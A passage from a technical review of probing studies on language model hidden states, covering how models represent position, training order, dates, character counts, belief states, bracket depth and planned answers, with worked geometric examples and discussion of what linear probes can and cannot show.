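| Position signal everywhere, windows in half the layers | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Position signal only in layers with windows | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Restricting the position signal to short windows made place harder to read from the hidden states, but not the object. This suggests that the place classifier depended on position information and not on the general quality of the states.

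Even when the objects are randomised, an item's rank is still tied to its token position. All the sentences have the same form, so the fifth box letter comes at about the same token number in every prompt, and a probe could learn "around token 40" instead of "fifth". Adding sentences of different lengths between the items would separate rank from position. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* reports evidence for rank in other models.

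Like the ten-bin progress classifiers, this one shows that the places are distinguishable but not that they lie in order.

A model may make little use of place in a particular task even when a probe can read it very well from the hidden states. Enouen and Galhotra transferred hidden states between prompts so that the answer showed what the model had relied on. The first model relied on the object in 56.6% of cases and on place in 17.6%. The third model, whose record of place was weaker, relied on place in 10.0%.

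### What the model learned most recently

Training order is the easiest of these targets to separate from wording, because researchers choose what the model learns and when. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless string of letters. They divided the people into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, making five passes through each group's data.

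Afterwards, they asked the model what each string meant, using a question format that was not in the training data. They averaged the hidden states for each of the six groups. The averages lay in exactly the order of training along one direction. The same direction worked for four separately trained models, two of which had learned more natural phrases instead of meaningless strings. The recent groups were further apart than the early ones.

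A linear probe also distinguished individual people in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers tested the probe on people it had not been trained on, so memorised names cannot explain the result. Accuracy was lower for groups that were adjacent in training, especially early ones. It fell to chance for a model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, so differences between the groups themselves probably do not explain the result either.

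The direction might still measure familiarity instead of time, and several results point that way:

- **Repeated exposure.** When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "most recent" end. The direction therefore does not record when the model first met the material. Groups next to the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed.
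- **More training.** Going through one group's data 15 times instead of 5 pushed it further towards the recent end, even though its place in the sequence was the same.
- **Unseen material.** Groups that the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end from the most recent group. A direction that separated seen from unseen groups also put the seen ones in the order of training.

Gradual forgetting would produce much the same pattern. The model's familiarity would be strongest for the last group, weakest for the first, and absent for the unseen groups. Extra training would also increase familiarity.

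Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the simplest versions of this explanation in a model trained in two stages. They chose the probe's training examples so that six statistics of the hidden state, such as its size, had similar distributions in both stages. In a separate test, they matched seven statistics of the model's output scores, which reflect its confidence. Each kind of matching lowered the probe's accuracy more than a random reduction of the data did at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on confidence over longer continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but accuracy stayed well above chance. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the signal, but not if it means only the model's visible confidence in its next words.

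In a final stage, the researchers trained the model on all six groups together for 30 more passes, in random order. By the end, the model had seen every group equally recently and equally often, so neither recency nor total exposure should separate them. The probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, or about 60 per cent for models trained on the natural phrases. Accuracy dropped in the first few passes and then stayed mostly flat. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove differences that do not interfere with the task. The remaining differences may reflect the order in which the model first learned the groups.

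The trace seems to be tied to people rather than to individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage containing a particular question with only about 60 per cent accuracy, and that signal disappeared after mixed training.

The model could also learn to report which of two stages a string came from. After further training on this task, it answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of strings left out of that training. The information is therefore accessible to the model, though the researchers do not claim that the model uses it in ordinary work.

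A direct way to test whether the direction tracks time or familiarity would be to train the model much more on an early group than on a later one. If the direction depended only on when the model last saw the material, the later group would still appear more recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the early group to appear more recent if the difference in training is large enough, for instance 30 rounds for the early group and 3 for the later one.

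## Does a straight-line readout mean a straight-line representation?

Dates, time horizons and training stages can all fall in order along a probe's direction without lying on a straight line inside the model. A linear probe ignores everything at right angles to its direction, so very different arrangements can give the same readings.

### A half circle that looks straight

Suppose a model places the stages of a text along a half circle. A token that is a fraction t of the way through has the state

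(−cos πt, sin πt)

The states start at (−1, 0), pass through (0, 1) and end at (1, 0). The second entry is the same at t and 1 − t, so a linear probe fitted to evenly spread tokens gives it no weight. The best probe is 0.5 plus 0.405 times the first entry.

| True position | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's reading | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Error | +0.09 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.09 |

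The readings increase from start to finish, and R² is 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. Points spread around a full circle and numbered in order from some starting point still give an R² of 0.61.

Comparing the linear probe with a more flexible one would not reveal the bend, because even a perfect nonlinear probe could add only 0.014 to the R² on the half circle. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that a two-layer network predicted progress no better than a linear probe, and Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no improvement from nonlinear probes for dates, but both results are compatible with a curve. The roughly logarithmic spacing of time horizons along a probe's direction describes only the readout, so the horizons could still lie on a curve in the hidden states.

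### Any order from a few points

With few points and many dimensions, a straight-line readout is possible even if the points don't follow a curve. Take three points in a plane: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). Along the direction (1, 2), their order is A, B, C. Along (2, 1) it is A, C, B, and along (−1, 1) it is B, A, C. Reversing these directions gives the other three possible orders.

If the average states of six groups spread over five dimensions, then for each of their 720 possible orders there is a direction that puts them in that order. A direction that puts the averages in the right order is therefore no evidence of order if the researcher used those averages to find it. Testing the direction on new examples from the same six groups doesn't help much, because they land near their group's average.

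Fitting the direction on other material makes the readout a real test, because a direction chosen in advance would put the six averages in the right order only once in 720 tries if they were scattered at random. The training-order result passes this kind of test, since a direction that separated seen from unseen material also put the seen groups in order.

Random data can also imitate more elaborate shapes. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data gave results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on how models arrange concepts.

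### Tests that tell shapes apart

One test is to fit the probe on part of the range and check it on the rest. The best linear probe fit on the first half of the half circle has an R² of 0.999 there. On the second half, its reading rises to 0.59 when the true position is 0.75, then falls to 0.49 at the end. On a straight line with even spacing, a probe fit the same way would stay correct. With uneven spacing, its readings would drift away from the true positions but keep rising.

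Another way to test for curvature is to examine the probe's errors. In the table above, they swing from positive to negative and back, as they often do when a straight line is fitted to a curve. A more direct test is to train a second linear probe to predict the *squared* distance from the middle of the range. On an evenly spaced straight line, this probe would fail completely, because no direction separates both ends from the middle. On the half circle, it has an R² of 0.997, higher than the probe for position.

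*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method searches for the functions of a label that a linear probe can recover best, instead of fixing the probe's target in advance. Modell applied it to the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates for songs, films and books. The most recoverable function was almost exactly the year, which agrees with the earlier result. But several wavy functions of the year were also recoverable, and combinations of the top five functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works. The dates therefore lie along a path that bends through several dimensions. Works from the same decade also share styles and subjects, which could cause some of the bending.

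Distances between average states are useful because they don't depend on a fitted direction. The table gives the distance between two points as a share of the largest distance in each shape.

| Gap, as a share of the range | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1 |
| High-dimensional random walk | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Full circle | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
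| Unordered, equally distant clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The half circle and the random walk give the same distance at a gap of half the range but different distances at a quarter, so a researcher needs to compare distances at several gaps to tell them apart. Noise makes this harder because it inflates small distances the most.

Distances can also establish order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the hidden states for each day of the week and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. The shortest route followed calendar order, which would be unlikely by chance because there are 360 possible routes.

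A curve can still preserve the spacing of what it encodes. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the similarity between nearby states depends only on how far apart their values are, which implies that distance *along* the curve is proportional to the distance between the values. On the half circle, equal steps in time are equal steps along the arc, even though the straight-line distance between two points isn't proportional to the time between them.

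### Comparing rival shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares candidate shapes systematically. For each shape, the method specifies how far apart every pair of labels should be. On a circle, for example, two dates a fraction δ of a year apart should be separated by a distance of 2 sin(πδ). The method then fits a linear map from the hidden states to three dimensions to reproduce those distances. The score, called *stress*, is the squared mismatch on held-out examples divided by the sum of the squared target distances, so lower is better.

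The researchers tried seven shapes on short passages about three people. One passage might say that Anna took a bus on 16 January, give dates for two other people, and end with "The first person that took a bus was". The main models had 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the tests on Llama models with up to 70 billion.

Tiblias and colleagues found that calendar dates fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies, such as "every 3 weeks", fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but the researchers had spaced their examples logarithmically and warn that this may have caused the result. For events between 1900 and 2000, a half circle fitted best in one of the models, and a straight line ranked third. The shape also depended on the question. When the passage ended by asking who was born in a certain season, the dates formed clusters at the last token instead of a circle.

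The scores of rival shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times to break ties. Resampling can show that a small difference is stable, but not that the best-scoring shape is the right one. They suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once. They also note that the method can compare only the shapes that researchers include.

The projection argument also applies here. With 365 dates and thousands of dimensions, a linear map might be able to place the dates' averages on almost any shape, and held-out sentences with the same dates would land in the right places. A control with random labels did much worse, but holding out whole dates would be a stricter test.

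### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) started much of the interest in curved representations with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state into a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When they grouped similar directions, some groups represented the days of the week or the months of the year in order around a circle.

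They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. To test whether the circle affected the answers, they moved the state at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

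Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The sum appears at the last token by layer 18, while a circle of answers appears there only in layers 22 to 25.

The best evidence comes from moving the relevant part of the model's state from a month question into a plain addition problem. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model then wrote the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never wrote a month. It also gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which would share one position on a circle of twelve months.

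This doesn't contradict the earlier intervention. Engels and colleagues changed which day the model read from the question, which should change the answer however the model does the arithmetic. The circle seems to store the month, and in this model the calculation uses a different format.

It is also unclear whether the gaps between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did.

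Pushing the state halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, computed as the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. When the researchers moved the state steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed in steps, little near each day and rapidly in between. The days therefore behave more like seven separate states in a ring than positions on a continuous circle. Days are discrete, so this may not apply to quantities such as progress, but it is a reason not to read meaning into the gaps between a few ordered averages.

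### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed study of a curved scale is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited width, which is common in training data. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, compare it with the usual line width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

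A linear probe predicted the character count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, even though the hidden states followed a curve, as in the half-circle example. The similarity between the two R² values is a coincidence. When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the averages, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. The researchers had first tried one-dimensional regression probes, which they report worked poorly. They found the curve only after another method revealed groups of features that respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65.

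Two interventions tested whether the model uses this part of the state. Removing it made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The second test used a line that had reached 42 characters of a 50-character limit, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average state for a different count. Making this change in just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model ended the line.

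These tests show that the six-dimensional subspace matters, but they don't show that its curvature does. Evidence that the curvature matters comes from the attention heads that detect the end of a line. These heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on a similar curve. In the residual stream, the directions for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's weights turn them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The weights of a random head in the same layer don't produce this alignment.

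In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best linear probe had an R² of 0.86. Removing three directions that contain the helix greatly increased the model's line-break errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to bring its states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on its output, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have helped partly through changes elsewhere, so the helix is not the whole mechanism.

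### Why a curve can be better than a line

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. The model has to distinguish 41 characters from 42, so neighbouring counts must be further apart than the noise. On a straight line, 150 counts spaced that far apart would require some very long vectors, and a transformer rescales its states to a standard size before using them.

Suppose every state must have length 1. If 150 counts lie on a straight line between two opposite points, neighbours are 0.013 apart. On a half circle they are 0.021 apart. Now let the state contain two pairs of numbers, like the two hands of a clock, with one hand making half a turn over the whole range and the other moving ten times as fast:

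(cos θ, sin θ, cos 10θ, sin 10θ) / √2, with θ running from 0 to π

Neighbouring counts are then about 0.15 apart, eleven times the distance on the line. Counts that differ by about 30 have the fast hand in the same place but the slow hand in different places. Extra dimensions let the curve wind more tightly without bringing distant counts together.

The other reason is that a curve makes comparison easier. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 30 with a width of 70 both give 2,100, though the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. If the count and width are positions on a circle, the dot product gives the cosine of the angle between them, which depends only on the difference between the count and the width.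 If the head first rotates one of the positions, the result can peak when, say, 8 characters remain. The model combines several heads with different rotations to estimate the space left on the line.

A short range seems to require much less curvature. Near the end of the network, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word, each from 1 to 15, on gently curved paths nearly at right angles. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A progress estimate accurate to a tenth of the trace might similarly need little more than a line, while an exact countdown over thousands of tokens would benefit from a curve.

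A curve can also arise without serving any such purpose. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles and arcs to how often words appear together. Months that are closer in the calendar appear together more often, as do years that are closer in history. They prove that simple word-vector models trained on such statistics will place months on a closed loop and years on an open curve. The position along each principal component rises and falls like a wave, and the waves repeat faster in later components. They found similar patterns in large language models.

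The theory also explains why a linear probe does so well on these curves, because adding waves of increasing frequency can approximate a straight ramp. For points around a full circle, the slowest wave accounts for 61 per cent of the variance in position, and the first five together account for 89 per cent. Even after the researchers deleted the data on how often months appear together, the word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

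The theory assumes that the association between calendar years falls off exponentially with the distance between them. Similarity also falls off exponentially in a random walk that loses a fraction of its state at each step. Drift along a text and word statistics can therefore produce similar curves, and the shape alone does not show which one produced them.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

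These results are often discussed as evidence for or against the *linear representation hypothesis*, a name used for more than one claim. In the version that Engels and colleagues describe, every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and a hidden state is the sum of a few such representations. Their circles are evidence against the first part of this version.

Engels and colleagues call a feature truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. By this definition, a circle is one two-dimensional feature rather than two linear features, one for each coordinate. Its coordinates can't be separated this way, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The character count is similar.

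Modell uses a weaker claim, that networks make important features accessible through linear projections. A feature can lie on a curve and still fit this claim, and the shape of the curve determines which functions of the label a linear probe can recover. The line-break result supports the weaker claim because a linear probe recovered the count very well, but it is evidence against the claim that every feature has a single direction. A successful linear probe for progress would also support only the weaker claim.

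The shape of one feature doesn't show whether hidden states are sums. Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on this from web text excerpts ending in a day of the week, where they replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt mostly shifted all seven states together and left the ring's arrangement intact. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter of states for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The context therefore seems to add much the same vector whichever day follows, as the hypothesis predicts.

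## What have probes shown where the true structure of a sequence is known?

With ordinary text, a researcher can count the tokens exactly but can't measure exactly how far an argument has progressed. A researcher who writes the process that generates an artificial sequence, however, knows the true value of the hidden quantity at every token and can check a probe against it.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

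A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer cannot see, and emits a visible token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". Its three hidden states are Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit a random digit).

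An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can only give each place a probability. These probabilities make up the observer's *belief state*. Write them as a row η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose the three places start equally likely and the first token is 0. Z always emits 0 and then moves to O, which gives O a weight of 1/3. R emits 0 half the time and then moves to Z, which gives Z a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for O and 1/3 for Z. If the next token is 1, only O can have emitted it, so the process must now be at R.

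| Tokens seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but not for the one after it. If the model has seen "0, 1", the second token to come is certain to be 0, but if it has seen "1, 0", the chance is only 1/4. A model that kept only its next-token prediction could not distinguish these two cases.

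A belief about three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a noisier three-state process, whose beliefs form a fractal pattern in the triangle. A linear regression from the last layer's 64 activations to the three probabilities reproduced the pattern, even when fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually over training.

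Counting tokens cannot explain this result. Each sequence began in a state drawn from the process's long-run distribution, so the average belief is the same at every position, and a predictor given only the position would have an R² of zero.

Next-token predictions could explain this result, because they correspond closely to beliefs in this process. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The regression recovered beliefs whose distances from each other agreed well with the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) but poorly with the distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

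However, the regression worked for this process only on the joined states of all layers. No block in a transformer reads every layer at once, so the result doesn't show that the model could make the same readout. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above.

The formula for updating beliefs works through a sequence one token at a time, whereas attention handles all the tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adapted the equations to this constraint and could then predict attention patterns and the geometry of the hidden states in detail.

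*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a later study in the same line of work, tested the prediction that a transformer tracks independent processes separately. The study merged the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens, so nothing in the training data marked the five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in all. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95 per cent of the variance in the model's activations fell to about 10. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each process. In these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token distribution, so the experiment doesn't show that the model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token.

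### What the last few tokens can explain

If older evidence goes out of date quickly, a belief depends mostly on recent tokens. A probe might then succeed by combining the last few tokens, even if the model has not learned to track anything.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared these possibilities by training two-layer transformers on four-state processes. The processes had the same hidden dynamics, but their tokens revealed the hidden state easily, moderately or hardly at all. The study fitted the same linear probe to the trained model, an untrained copy and a list of the last four tokens. The errors below measure the distance between predicted and true beliefs, so zero is perfect.

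| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe on the trained model | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Error, trained model | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Error, untrained model | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Error, last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

Training the model hardly improved the probe's high R² values, and a linear probe on four tokens did better than one on the model's hidden states in every setting. This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which a fractal emerged during training. The two results may be compatible if a weighted sum of a few tokens approximates X's beliefs well, but the fine detail of the fractal depends nonlinearly on longer stretches of text.

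Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied ordinary language models, which had no special training on such processes and had to work out the pattern from the prompt. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs almost perfectly from the second layer onwards when it used 243 principal components.

They then replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a different sequence, to test whether the prediction would change to match the new belief. In one setting, the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, so a good prediction required evidence from many tokens. The probe already scored well in the first three layers, but replacing the last token's state in those layers did not change the prediction. Later layers could probably still collect evidence from the earlier tokens, whose hidden states the researchers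 had not replaced.

In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the beliefs well, but the replacement failed entirely. Replacing the last layer's entire final state must reproduce the other sequence's output, so a failure there means that the model was bad at the task and its predictions did not follow the correct belief even without the replacement.

Of the predictors that Dai and colleagues tried, one that weights the last few tokens best explained what drives the output. They conclude that these models approximate the ideal calculation over a limited window, even where a longer window would predict better. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *In-Context Language Learning*, using transformers trained on strings from randomly generated automata. Counts of short token combinations approximated the models' predictions well, and the hidden states encoded such counts.

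Belief states are harder to identify when the process that generates the sequence is unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for groups of learned features that span a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Features that cover different ranges of one variable can also form this shape. Only one of the candidate groups passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

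### Bracket depth

Nested brackets provide a quantity that goes down as well as up. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open:

| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear function of position accounts for only 21 per cent of the variance in depth here. A predictor that also used the string's total length could do better, because a balanced string ends at depth zero and tends to be deepest somewhere in the middle.

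*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a way for a transformer to compute depth. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. Its output at token t is

depth / t

A depth of 2 gives 0.5 at token 4 and 0.05 at token 40, the same value as a depth of 10 at token 200, so the value at this stage depends on both depth and position. The feed-forward block then converts it into a separate vector for each depth, all at right angles to one another. The next attention layer uses these vectors to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

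This design was made by hand, and trained models may do something else. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer models on strings with one, two, four or six kinds of brackets, where different kinds could interleave freely. Even linear probes recovered the depth of each kind with high accuracy, while a control task with random labels stayed near chance. To check that a probe can find depth when it is known to be there, the researchers also compiled a transformer directly from a depth-counting program, and the same procedure worked on it.

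The probes were more accurate when the strings had more kinds of brackets, although that sounds like a harder task. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because the depth of each kind then changes less often. Each depth probably also stays lower, since the strings had at most 50 tokens, and a narrow range is easier to guess. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the models use the depths.

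Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to 10 deep, where each bracket had to close in the right order. The models were almost perfect at choosing the closing bracket. A ridge regression for depth was much less accurate:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Correlation | R² |
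|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | Similar strings | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Up to 64 tokens | 128 tokens or more | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Depth of at most 4 | Strings reaching depth 8 or more | 0.38 | −1.00 |

When the researchers measured the correlation separately at each stage of the string, it was only about 0.40 to 0.45, with no trend from beginning to end. Position may therefore account for part of the overall correlation of 0.67, though depth also varies less within a stage, which by itself lowers the correlation.

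The model may still represent depth in long or deep strings despite the negative R² values. If each depth has its own vector, as in the hand-built design, a linear probe trained on depths up to 4 has no information about the vector for depth 8. Probes could then easily classify the depths in their training data but could not extrapolate to deeper ones.

When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had little effect, which they read as evidence that depth is decodable but the models don't use it.

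That reading may be too strong. They fitted the probe on the last layer's output, after attention had already found the matching bracket, so the model may already have used depth by then. In a further experiment, they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that attention compares, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Depth probes on large language models need another precaution, because the text may state the depth. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, recovered depth with 75 to 82 per cent accuracy in three models. The probe was most accurate on Gemma-2-9B, which got none of the bracket problems right, and they conclude that this model holds the right structure but can't use it. But the reasoning text in these tests states the depth at every step, in phrases such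 as "stack depth is 2", and the probe used the hidden state at the end of the step, so it could have succeeded by reading a number that had just appeared in the text.

### Steps of a hidden calculation

The CODI method trains a model to replace its written reasoning with a fixed number of vectors, which it computes one after another before answering. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether these vectors correspond to the steps of a calculation.

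Their task takes a list of numbers and updates a running value, using only the remainder after division by 50:

new value = old value × next number + 1

For the list 4, 13, 6, the running value starts at 4, becomes 3 (the remainder of 53), and then becomes 19. A step-by-step reasoner must find the 3 before it can give the answer 19.

A small transformer with six reasoning vectors computed this intermediate value. A linear probe could decode it with near certainty from the start of the hidden reasoning, and it remained decodable through all six vectors. Probes could not decode the last number in the list, 6 in this example, from any of the vectors. That number reached the answer through direct attention to the input.

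Both intermediate values were decodable when there were three updates, but usually only the last one or two were when there were four or more. The model did not represent one step of the calculation in each vector, so the output of a probe that counted vectors would rise steadily from 1 to 6 without measuring how many updates the model had done.

Signs of step-by-step computation survived for many composite divisors but largely vanished for primes, where accuracy also fell. Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much earlier information each step discards. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier history no longer affects the answer. With a prime divisor such as 53, different remainders stay different after multiplying by 10, so all of the history still affects the answer. Liang and Pan found the same transition in a second task,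 where they could directly control how much information each step discarded.

The earlier steps might still exist in a nonlinear form, although the same methods found intermediate values in the shorter problems. The model might also combine several updates at once.

### Plans read from the prompt

The intermediate values in the CODI task are known, so researchers can tell which of them a state contains. When researchers study planning in ordinary answers, they usually know only how the answer turned out.

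In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden states at the end of a prompt for six features of the coming answer: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. The probes, which were small nonlinear networks, predicted all six features better than chance. They scored lower on datasets they had not been trained on, but still above chance.

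The study counts any such success as planning, which makes a finding of planning almost automatic. Many of these features have simpler explanations. The remaining-length studies found that prompt wording alone predicts some of an answer's length. A hard question makes a wrong answer more likely whether or not the model has planned one, and a model can choose the right option by recognising it from the question, without planning. The animal in a story is the best evidence of planning, because the prompt does not specify it.

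Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, then attention to local detail, then a clearer plan. But they had trained the probes on states at the end of the prompt. States in the middle of a story differ from those in many ways, and this difference could explain the dip. The animal probe was last tested just before the model named the animal, so it may have detected the next word.

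Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, consider probe scores too unreliable to settle how far ahead a model plans. A score depends partly on how complex the target is, so comparing scores for near and distant tokens can mislead. They found that even in simple controlled settings, probe scores may not track the true amount of information.

They used mutual information instead. A separate network compresses each block of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, and the researchers count how often code a in one block occurs with code b in another:

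I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

When two blocks each take one of two equally common codes, their mutual information I is 1 bit if the codes always match, 0.28 bits if they match 80 per cent of the time, and zero if they are unrelated. High mutual information between the states before an answer and the states that produce a later token suggests that the early computation is already relevant to that token.

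When a task required looking ahead, the early states shared information with tokens well beyond the next one, while in text governed by local grammar they shared it mostly with tokens near the next one. The models also encoded information about correct continuations that they did not output.

This method avoids fitting a probe to a chosen label, but the compressing network still determines which details are kept. Early and late states can also share information because of a common cause, such as a prompt about chess that makes both concern chess. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within an experiment and do not treat them as a direct measure of planning. Their path-finding and artificial grammar tasks are more informative than ordinary text because the researcher can work out how much foresight each task requires.

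### Fillers and roles

The probes in this section recover different things, such as a belief, a depth or an intermediate value. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes a structure that would explain why linear probes work for many kinds of content. It treats a hidden state as a set of *fillers* bound to *roles*. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the fillers are the digits and the roles are first, second and third place. Without the roles, the sum of the digit vectors would be the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1.

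To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers. The whole sequence is the sum of these tables. Take a filler (1, 2) in the first place and (3, 1) in the second, with role vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sum is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

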